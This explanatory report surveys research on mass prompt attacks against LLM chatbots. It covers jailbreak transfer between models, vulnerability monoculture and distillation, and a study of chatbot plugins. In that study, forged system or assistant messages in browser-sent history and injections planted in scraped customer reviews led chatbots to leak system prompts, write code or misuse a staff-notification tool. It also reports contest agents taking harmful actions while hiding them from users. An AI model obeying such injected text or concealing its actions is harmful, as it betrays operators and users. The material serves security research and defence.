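# Automated prompt attacks on many chatbot deployments at once

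## What a prompt attack is and what it takes to repeat one

A prompt attack is a piece of text that makes a large language model give an answer or take an action that its developer or operator has forbidden. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text and produce more text, and in many products they can also search the web, send email or run commands. The attacker only writes text and does not break into a computer or alter the program. Companies run a fairly small number of models inside a very large number of products, so a text that works in one product may work in many others, and software can send it to all of them.

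### One sequence of tokens

A model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) lists what a typical chatbot's input contains: a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions; the conversation so far; and any text the software has fetched from elsewhere, such as a product page. The software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

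Developers use role tags to mark which parts of a model's input come from the operator, the user or a tool (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). They also train models to give the operator's text the most authority and to use fetched content only as information, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. But the ranking is a learned tendency that nothing in the program enforces.

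SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a fix. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. The fix is to send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models allow no such fix because they have no internal separation between commands and data and only predict the next token. Training and labelling add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

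In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in different role tags so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they ran the classifiers on text whose style did not match its tag, the readings followed the style. The readings also predicted behaviour: in 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can act through tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. These results are evidence that the boundary between roles is weak inside the model, and not only that models sometimes disregard it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in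 the system prompts also occur in the user messages, depending on how the text is split into tokens. Any two large bodies of English would overlap heavily, but this still means that a filter cannot pick out commands by their vocabulary.

It is unclear whether the weakness is permanent. David C thinks developers may never remove it entirely. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan contrast models with a drive-through worker, who would not hand over the till just because a customer included it in an order. They write that nobody yet knows how much of the problem comes from the design of language models and how much from their training.

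### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's safety rules, for example by giving instructions for making a weapon. Kaya and colleagues count two parties in a jailbreak, the company that provides the model and the user who works against it. Prompt injection adds a third, the operator who built a product on the model.

Direct prompt injection is an attack by the user on the operator. For example, a visitor to a shop's website types something that overrides the shop's instructions, and the sales chatbot starts writing computer code or offering discounts. The request is an attack because the operator forbade it, even if it is harmless in itself and the developer's safety rules don't cover it.

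In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an AI system will read while working for somebody else. The attacker may never use the system directly. David C gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the software to approve it, and the victim is the recruiter who had the software read the CV.

Not all authors use these terms this way. The essay by Schneier and Raghavan uses "prompt injection" for all three, and Ye and colleagues classify a jailbreak as injection if it imitates a more privileged role. Anyone comparing success rates between papers has to check which attack the authors measured.

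### Model, deployment and instance

Suppose a shop, a bank and a software company all build on the same model, meaning one trained network, such as a particular version of GPT or Claude. The shop's chatbot, the bank's chatbot and the software company's coding assistant are three deployments of that model. Each has its own system prompt, data and tools. The shop's chatbot can look up orders, the bank's can perhaps show a balance, and the coding assistant can edit files and run commands. When 500 customers talk to the bank's chatbot at once, 500 instances of the model are running within one deployment.

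An attack on one instance normally ends with that conversation. It doesn't change the model or affect other conversations, so an attacker who wants to compromise 500 conversations has to get the text into all 500. If the bank rewrites its system prompt, only the bank's chatbot changes, but if the developer retrains the model, all three deployments change once they move to the new version.

The three deployments also differ in which attacks can work on them. A jailbreak aimed at the developer's rules has some chance of working on all three, since those rules are part of the model's training. A direct injection aimed at the shop's instructions may not apply to the bank's deployment.

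### Four conditions for a mass attack

For one prompt attack to become a mass attack, the manipulation must work again on the same system and also work on other systems. The attacker must be able to deliver it with little money or effort and gain something from each success.

A short formula shows how these combine. Let an attacker send one text to *N* deployments. Let *s* be the share of them that are open to the attack, *r* the chance that it works on such a deployment when delivered once, *v* the average worth of a success, *c* the cost of one delivery, and *F* the cost of finding the text in the first place. The expected gain is then

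*N* × (*s* × *r* × *v* − *c*) − *F*

The conditions are met when *r*, *s* and *v* are well above zero and *c* is close to zero. If any of the first three falls to zero, adding targets cannot make up for it. *F* is counted only once, however many targets there are. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. That is real progress against someone who wants one answer, but spread over 10,000 targets, seven hours comes to about two and a half seconds each.

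**Working again on the same system.** A model chooses among likely next tokens partly by chance, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often attacks succeed, drawn from a public contest in indirect prompt injection. The contest's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them leading systems of 2025. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, success required both a harmful action and a final answer that hid it from the user; the other nine required only one of the two. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

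The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Many failed on the same model they had broken before, partly because a collection of successes includes some lucky ones. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. These failures matter little to an attacker who can retry, but an attacker can't retry if the system reads the injection only once. If each try succeeds half the time and the tries are independent, at least one of three tries will succeed 87.5% of the time.

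A change to the system breaks this condition. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, it took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Such patches stop a known text more reliably than they stop variations of it. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase without limit.

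**Working on other systems.** The other system may be a second deployment of the same model, with different instructions and tools around it, or it may run a different model. Success on a model other than the one the attacker developed the text on is called transfer. Transfer rates varied widely in the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models at rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5, but they worked at rates of 25% to 64% on other vulnerable models. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and the rates may be inflated because contestants could carry a trick from one model to the next while writing their attacks. Differences between systems can prevent transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict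 Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how alike two models' internal representations are, as well as on the strength of the jailbreak.

A chatbot on a public website answers anyone who opens the page, so a script can deliver an attack to many chatbots. With indirect injection, the attacker may only have to publish the text once and wait for AI systems to read it. Sign-in requirements, payment and limits on messages per user make delivery harder, as does any need to tailor the text to its target. Contestants in the injection contest could see the whole conversation before the point of attack, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Outside a contest, an attacker would first have to discover these details for each deployment, which is one reason Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

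**A yield on each target.** An attack can succeed and still gain the attacker nothing. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a car dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a vehicle for one dollar; the dealership declined to honour the deal. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two jailbreak techniques to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that an attacker can look for techniques that reduce accuracy less.

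Repeating an attack also gains little when every target gives the same thing. A forbidden recipe is worth no more from the thousandth chatbot than from the first, whereas each hijacked email assistant holds a different person's mail. In Infosecurity Magazine's 2026 conference report, *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, warns that a successful injection against an agent can set off a chain of actions rather than just produce a bad answer. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. Operators therefore limit what an attacker can gain by giving a model few tools and few privileges, especially while it is processing a stranger's text.

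### Two meanings of "universal"

Much of the research literature calls attacks universal, in two senses that relate to different conditions. In the first sense, an attack works across requests. Cunningham and colleagues use the word for jailbreaks that consistently get past a model's safeguards on most of the target questions in one domain, and they tested for this with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Davies describes a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic remark. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines universal jailbreaks as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories, and AISI reports finding them in every system it tested.

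The second sense is working across models. Dziemian and colleagues searched their successful attacks for near-identical texts that had worked in several places. They called these texts universal, using one word for both universality across tasks and transfer across models. The largest group contained 63 texts and covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

The ambiguity is older than chatbots. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes small pixel changes that make an image-recognition program mislabel almost any photograph. Changes computed for one network, VGG-19, also fooled each of the other networks tested more than 53% of the time, and the paper calls them "doubly-universal". *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) separates the two properties, using "universal" for an attack that works on any input and "transfer" for reusing an attack on another model.

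The jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows why the two properties need to be separated. It was universal in the first sense, but the result does not show whether it works on any other model. Someone who wants thousands of shop chatbots, on various models, to grant the same discount needs only transfer, while someone who wants many different forbidden answers from a single model needs only universality across requests.

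## Why one manipulation can work on many models

The shop, the bank and the software company in the earlier example all use the same model. Their chatbots therefore have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Given the same tokens, all three compute the same probabilities for the next token. If the developer's safety training missed some way of phrasing a forbidden request, all three chatbots have that gap.

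### What deployments of one model have in common

In practice, the three chatbots receive different tokens because their system prompts differ. The system prompt comes before the attack text, and a model's internal representation of each token (a list of numbers) depends on every token before it. The same attack text therefore produces somewhat different internal values in the shop's chatbot than in the bank's. An attack that barely works on one may fail on the other, but a stronger attack is more likely to work on both.

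Filters make a bigger difference because they sit outside the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and a monitor. It rates content filters as very effective against misuse, although they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. An attacker who can manipulate the model alone may still fail against a shop that screens its chatbot's answers. But if the developer supplies the same filter to every customer, the filter is another thing the deployments share.

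An attack's goal depends on the tools the chatbot can use, so getting the shop's chatbot to reveal an order and getting the coding assistant to run a command will usually take different texts. Operators also often reuse the software around the model. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that systems with the same agent software, system prompts or data sources have the same injection flaws, as do websites that install the same chatbot plugin.

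Random sampling also makes identical models behave differently. Angell and colleagues note that one version of GPT-4 gave varying answers even with its randomness set to zero. In their tests, they drew ten answers to every attack, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). They call the mean of the ten scores the attack's strength and the highest its success. The highest score matters to an attacker who can retry, while an attacker who sends a text once to each of 10,000 deployments depends on the mean. If the text works on 30% of draws, it will work on about 3,000 deployments, and no operator can know in advance whether their chatbot will be among them.

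### Transfer between different models

Two models from different developers have different weights and often split text into different tokens, so it is less obvious why an attack on one should work on the other. Angell and colleagues suspect that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents a text in context. If so, models that represent texts in similar ways would have similar flaws.

To test this, the researchers needed a measure of similarity between models that was unrelated to safety training. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one about four-fifths of the way through the network. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 closest others. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The measure uses only which prompts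 are near each other, so it can compare networks of different sizes.

The attacks came from an existing collection of 33 jailbreak strategies, each applied to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 inputs. The team ran them on 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and measured how well an input's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor between highly similar models. It was also good for some dissimilar pairs, so transfer does not depend on similarity alone. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

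These results show that the attacks that are strongest on one model tend to be the ones that break a similar model, but they don't measure what share of attacks succeeds. An attacker can still benefit by ranking attacks on a downloaded model and using that ranking to choose which texts to try first elsewhere.

Models become similar because developers build them from similar material. Ghanem, who writes about AI systems that produce, review and test software, distinguishes several things that models can share. Models trained on overlapping public text learn the same idea of what is normal. Models that descend from the same base weights, or that learned from the same other model, tend to be vulnerable to the same adversarial inputs. Shared safety-training data and tests produce shared refusal habits. Buying from a second vendor mostly removes the overlap in safety-training data and tests, but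 the public text usually remains the same. One study that Ghanem cites examined some 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. This is evidence that models share mistakes, but it only suggests that the same attacks would work on them.

Ghanem also takes a formula from older research on software reliability, which applies to two chatbots as well. Suppose the first breaks under a share *p*₁ of the attacks in some collection and the second under a share *p*₂. The share that breaks both is

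*p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two fail on the same attacks. If each breaks under 10% of the attacks and their weaknesses are unrelated, 1% of the attacks break both. If 5% break both, the covariance is four percentage points, and an attack that has worked on the first chatbot has a 50% chance on the second instead of 10%. Reliability researchers found positive covariance long before language models. When Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, since some inputs are hard for everyone.

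### What a student model inherits

In distillation, a developer deliberately makes models more alike by training one, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers do this because it takes little compute to pass on ability this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, distilled its reasoning model R1 into several Qwen and Llama models.

Angell and colleagues tested whether a model that learns another model's abilities also picks up its weaknesses. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained a student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals to keep its safeguards intact. The similarity score rose in all three pairs, from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with the largest gain, even though the student never saw how its teacher responded to a harmful request. Jailbreaks that were strong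 on the student also became more successful on the teacher, whether they came from the existing collection or from a search run against the student itself.

This is better evidence than the comparison of 20 models because the researchers changed the similarity themselves and then saw transfer increase. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because models in the same family already share so much of their training. An attacker could therefore prepare a stand-in for a closed model without sending the closed model any suspicious requests. Angell and colleagues conclude that stronger refusal training cannot prevent this kind of attack, and they recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers.

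### The monoculture argument

The idea that sameness is itself a security risk comes from an older dispute about operating systems. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities, so attackers had to guess very little about their targets.

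Geer and colleagues distinguish two ways of preparing for failure, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares, which works well against random faults. It does little against an attack that can reach every machine, because the spare has the same flaw as the original. Protection against such an attack requires diversity, as when a farmer plants more than one crop. A bank that adds a second instance of its chatbot's model gains redundancy but no diversity.

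The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case, although it stated in the introduction that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Software can also be diversified within a single product, without breaking up the market. *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (eWeek, 2006) reported Microsoft's announcement that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make the system more resilient to worms. Deployments of one language model share the same weights and differ only in what operators put around the model, which operators usually choose for reasons other than diversity.

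A monoculture can also arise without a monopolist's tactics, because every buyer may have good reason to pick the same product. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some errors, or use a shared algorithm that makes fewer errors. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from a list with the same errors as the first firm's, whereas its own ranking would assess the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough that each firm does best to use them whatever the other does, yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used them.

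This hiring model has no attacker, and the harm it describes is poorer hiring. It is relevant to chatbots because it shows that a business can sensibly pick the most robust model on the market even if every other business does the same and they all end up with the same weaknesses. How much harm this convergence does is disputed even for hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, and leaves other models of monoculture open. Neither result can settle the question for prompt attacks, because a hiring algorithm makes its errors on whichever candidates happen to apply, while an attacker searches for inputs on which every chatbot fails.

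The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes widely used AI models as single points of failure. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, with billions of users between them. One vulnerability can therefore cause failures in several sectors at once. Even "ostensibly independent" models may share vulnerabilities, the report adds, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Such a wide range of applications also makes thorough testing before release very difficult, and later repairs disrupt the services that depend on the model. However, a single repair by the developer can protect every deployment of the model. The warning doesn't include an estimate of how many deployments one attack would break.

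### Counting the attacks that a group of models needs

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how concentrated the weaknesses of a group of models are. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the group, divided by the number of models in the group. The usual measurements do not show this concentration, because an attack success rate describes one model at a time and a transfer rate describes the reach of a single attack.

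Take one forbidden request and a group of *M* models. Let *C*(*a*) be the set of models that attack *a* breaks, and let *V* be a set of attacks. If the attacker wants to break a share 1 − δ of the group, then

SAR = (1/*M*) × min { |*V*| : |⋃ *C*(*a*) for *a* in *V*| ≥ (1 − δ) × *M* }

SAR is the size of the smallest set of attacks that together break enough models, divided by *M*. The attacks must stay within a fixed budget, such as a maximum number of added tokens. If no set of attacks breaks enough models, SAR is 1 by convention. A low SAR means that the models share their weaknesses.

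Suppose five chatbots face three attacks. Attack A breaks chatbots 1, 2 and 3, attack B breaks 3 and 4, and attack C breaks only 5. Breaking 80% of the group means breaking four chatbots, which takes both A and B, so SAR at 80% is 2/5. Breaking all five takes all three attacks, so SAR at 100% is 3/5. At 60%, attack A is enough, so SAR is 1/5, the lowest possible value for a group of five.

In a second group of five, each chatbot can be broken only by an attack that fails on the other four. Every chatbot in both groups can be broken, so testing one model at a time would give both groups the same rating. But breaking 80% of the second group takes four attacks, and its SAR is 4/5.

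Nobody can list every possible attack on real models, and even with a complete list, finding the smallest set of attacks is a computationally hard problem called set cover. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore estimate SAR greedily. Their program searches for one input that breaks as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats the search on the rest. If a joint search breaks no models, the program attacks one of the remaining models alone. It stops when it has broken enough models or has none left to try.

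The estimate can only be too high, apart from errors in judging which answers count as harmful. Suppose there are six chatbots. One attack breaks 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy program starts with the third attack because it breaks the most chatbots, and then needs both of the others to reach 1 and 6. It reports three attacks when two would have been enough. The paper shows that the greedy count is at most (1 + ln *τ*/*α*) times the true minimum, where *τ* is the number of models to break and *α* is the share of the best possible coverage that each search is guaranteed to achieve. For eight models and a perfect search, the count could be up to about three times the minimum. Real searches also miss some attacks, and because nobody can measure *α*, the bound can't guarantee how close any particular estimate is to the minimum.

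### What distillation did to three groups of models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three groups of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. When the attack could change the image only slightly, the group with the most varied designs and training had a substantially higher SAR than the other two. They then trained the varied group further on labels from one shared teacher. After that, breaking 85% of the group took substantially fewer attacks, though the individual programs were about as easy to break as before.

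The language model experiments used one group of six models (five Qwen and one Llama) and another of eight models from five developers. The researchers tested each group in its original state, after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and then after further training on reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks were strings of tokens added to harmful requests. The table gives the mean number of attacks per request, and the figures for half of a group were calculated from the published SAR values.

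| Group and share to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Both groups became easier to break at each step. Most of the fall in the number of attacks needed came with DeepSeek-R1 in the group of eight, and nearly all of it came with the Opus traces in the group of six. Someone planning a mass attack rarely needs to break every target, so the rows for half of a group matter more to them. Even before distillation, one or two attacks per request were typically enough to break half the models.

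A third experiment followed ten small models while they learned from DeepSeek-R1. SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks a model withstands, fell by 5.3%. SAR also dropped earlier in training. In the paper's interpretation, distillation makes the models' weaknesses overlap as well as making each model weaker.

That reading is plausible, but the experiments do not fully separate the effect of sharing a teacher from the effect of further training. Angell and colleagues note that fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's refusals. If every model becomes a little weaker, each attack breaks a few more of them and the count falls, even if the models have not become more alike. All the distilled language models learned from the same one or two teachers. Testing a group in which every student had a different teacher would separate the two effects.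 The two percentages are also on different scales, so the threefold difference between them means little.

The paper supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The six original models had received no safety training, so they may have seemed resistant before distillation partly because they didn't answer requests properly. The paper also names Opus 4.6 as the teacher in the main text but Opus 4.5 in the appendix, and gives the number of test requests as 100 in one place and 25 in another.

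### From open models to commercial chatbots

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models were open, and the main search could read the probabilities each model assigned to possible next tokens. The models also answered deterministically, so an attack that worked once would work every time. Someone who attacks a shop's chatbot sees only its replies, and cannot tell whether a failure came from the model, the system prompt, a filter or chance. In the appendix, the authors report the same trend for a search that used only the models' text answers. For that search they selected the requests separately for the original and the distilled models, 25 for one and 22 for the other, which weakens the comparison.

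The results also don't show that one attack can break every model. One undistilled group needed more than three attacks per request to cover all its models, the other needed more than five, and different forbidden requests may need different sets of attacks. The greedy method overestimates these numbers, though, and an attacker using a script can send five texts almost as easily as one. The measure also gives each model equal weight, but thousands of deployments may run one popular model. A single attack on that model could then reach a larger share of real products than the figures for a varied group suggest.

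### Attacks that do not transfer

Transfer often fails, as it did from Qwen3 VL 235B to Claude Opus 4.5 in the injection contest. Angell and colleagues call it inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against heavily safety-tuned models. Some reported transfer may also result from lenient judging. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judge models count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful, and so overestimate transfer considerably.

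The most thorough negative result is for images. Many chatbots accept images, and a program can adjust an image's pixels until a model that sees it answers forbidden requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested such images on more than 40 open models. An image always worked on the model they had developed it on, for many different requests, but it had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same image-processing component or the same underlying language model. An image they developed against eight models at once worked on all eight and on none outside the group.

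Image attacks transferred partly between models that had started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data. On these near-copies, the share of answers that were both harmful and useful rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked directly. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. After two more passes through the same data, the score was about 40%, close to the roughly 30% that the model reached without any attack. A routine model update may therefore make an attack much less effective, at least for image attacks.

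Schaeffer and colleagues found strong transfer only when they developed an image against eight close relatives of the target model. They report that serious efforts mostly failed to find transferable image attacks, but they do not claim that such attacks are impossible. Other researchers have since reported images that transfer across models and across requests, and they attribute the earlier failures to methods that fitted the image too closely to the one model used for development. If they are right, the earlier failures were due to the search method as much as to the models.

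The findings on text and images are compatible if an attack transfers to the extent that it exploits something the models share. Most of the strategies in the collection that Angell and colleagues used are ways of phrasing or disguising a request, and models trained on much the same text process them in similar ways. Pixel changes computed on a single network, however, can depend on quirks of that network's weights. Replacing one model with another therefore protects an operator more against attacks fitted closely to the old model than against a well-phrased request. It protects less against both if the new model learned from the old one.

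## Chatbot plugins that share the same flaw across thousands of websites

Two shops that use models from different developers can still have the same weakness if they installed the same chatbot software. Small businesses rarely write this software themselves. They install a plugin, a ready-made component that adds a chat window to a website and connects it to a commercial model. In a study that appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Kaya and colleagues examined 17 unnamed plugins and found two flaws that many of them shared.

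Seven of the plugins run only on WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and ten are commercial services that work on any site. The researchers left out larger customer-service platforms such as Zendesk, which they consider less prone to these flaws. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces that the plugins leave in a page's code. The August 2024 archive contained 10,417 websites with one of the plugins, and the April 2025 archive contained 17,474. The owners included local governments, universities and international airports. Three plugins accounted for about 70% of the 2024 sites, and the most popular one was on about 4,000.

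A trace of a chatbot in a site's code doesn't prove that the chatbot works. When the team checked 200 randomly chosen sites by hand, 162 displayed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. A common fault was that the owner had used up their OpenAI allowance. At a rate of 125 in 200, about 6,500 of the sites in the 2024 list had a working chatbot. The site counts for each flaw are also too high, because they include sites whose chatbots don't work.

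### From the browser to the model and back

When a visitor types a question, the browser sends it to a server that belongs to the website or the plugin's vendor. The server adds the operator's system prompt and often relevant passages from the website, then passes everything to the company that runs the model. The answer comes back the same way.

The software tags each message in the model's input with one of four roles: system for the operator's instructions, user for the visitor's messages, assistant for the chatbot's earlier answers, and tool for text the software has fetched. The instruction hierarchy ranks the system role highest and the tool role lowest. The model cannot check who wrote a message, so this ranking protects the operator only if the software always labels the visitor's text as user and fetched text as tool.

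Models also don't store a conversation between answers, so the software has to resend the earlier messages with every question. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) describes this history as infrastructure that an attacker can modify like any other. In eight of the 17 plugins, the visitor's browser sent the history with each new question, and the server accepted it without checking whether anyone had altered it.

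The operator then loses control of the conversation, because a visitor can alter the request to make the chatbot appear to have already agreed to something, or add messages that never existed. Seven of the eight plugins accepted forged messages under the system role, which the model treated as further instructions from the operator. None of the plugins showed the forgeries in the dashboards where operators review conversations. About 8,000 sites used the eight plugins.

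Accepting unchecked data from a browser is an old mistake in web programming. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a review of 295 security advisories for software related to language models, likewise found mostly conventional weaknesses. In chatbot plugins, the mistake has the new effect of giving a stranger the operator's authority over a model.

### Customer reviews in the chatbot's knowledge

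The other flaw is in how plugins collect text to help their chatbots answer questions about the website. Fifteen plugins had scraping tools, which copy the visible text of the site's pages, often on a schedule. In the researchers' tests, these tools copied customer reviews and comments along with the shop's own product descriptions. Anyone who can post a review could plant an indirect prompt injection that affects other customers' conversations for as long as the text stays in the chatbot's collection. A forged history affects only the attacker's own conversation, unless the chatbot has tools that can affect things outside it.

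Kaya and colleagues checked how often outsiders' text had already reached chatbots on 100 e-commerce sites that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six of the sites displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked those sites' chatbots about particular complaints, without posting anything themselves, and 13 repeated details that only the reviews contained. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 8% and 21%. The method also misses some cases, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers.

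Most of the plugins then gave the scraped text more authority than it should have had. Seven inserted it under the system role, four under the assistant role, three under the user role and only one under the tool role.

### The same request to 300 live chatbots

In a test that came close to a mass attack, the researchers asked chatbots on 300 randomly selected websites for their system prompts. All the sites used the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of the chatbots. Adding a forged message raised this to 56% when the message had the system role and 55% when it had the assistant role. 219 chatbots revealed their prompts under at least one of the two roles.

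In the earlier formula for an attacker's gain, *s* × *r* is the share of targets on which a text works when delivered once. That share was a little over half for this plugin and this request. The value of each success, *v*, was low because most of the prompts contained nothing secret. Of the prompts the team obtained, 76% contained more than four-fifths of a published template, and 31% were exact copies.

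Operators could have made their chatbots differ by changing the system prompts, but most kept the default, which also helps attackers. Someone who tests an attack against four templates has in effect tested it against most of these websites, even without knowing which template each one uses.

### What role boundaries and system prompts protected

For controlled tests, Kaya and colleagues built a simulated shop chatbot from 35 product pages of a company that sells water bottles. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three system prompts, ten times in each configuration. The basic prompt, which resembles the most common template, gave the chatbot a sales role with no strict limits. The hardened prompt told it to refuse tasks outside its role, and the third version also explicitly prohibited coding.

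The attacks tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write a computer program, or misuse a tool that notifies staff. The tool attack succeeded if the chatbot posted a link of the attacker's choice in a channel that the whole company could read. The table gives the share of runs in which each attack worked. Only OpenAI's five models accept additional system messages mid-conversation, so the last column covers fewer models than the others.

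| Goal and system prompt | User role | Forged assistant message | Forged system message (OpenAI only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal prompt, basic | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Reveal prompt, hardened | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| Reveal prompt, coding ban | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write code, basic | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Write code, hardened | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Write code, coding ban | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse tool, basic | 37% | 48% | 30% |
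| Misuse tool, hardened | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| Misuse tool, coding ban | 37% | 71% | 60% |

The paper reports that forging messages raised success rates three- to eightfold overall, but the effect varied widely. With a hardened prompt, visitors confined to the user role never got the chatbot to write code, while a forged assistant message worked in 38% of runs. When the goal was to misuse the tool, forging an assistant message less than doubled the success rate, because the attack often worked without it.

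Hardening the system prompt worked well against unrelated tasks when the role boundaries were intact, and it still helped when they were not. It did not protect the tool from misuse. The three Gemini models misused the tool in every run under the user role, whichever system prompt they had, while the OpenAI models almost never did. An operator who adds a firm instruction to stay on topic may therefore block free coding help without preventing the more dangerous tool misuse.

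Kaya and colleagues attribute the effect of forged roles to how developers train the instruction hierarchy. The training examples show users trying to override the operator. When software labels an attacker's message as the operator's, the input does not resemble those examples, so the training does little to make the model refuse. Labelling messages correctly does not fully prevent these attacks, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer roles partly from the style of a text.

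In the test of indirect injection, a malicious review contained instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and present the results to a customer. The attack worked in 6% to 13% of runs when the software inserted the scraped text under the tool role, depending on the system prompt and on whether tags marked the text as data. When the software instead appended the text to the system prompt, as several plugins do, the attack worked in 28% to 41% of runs.

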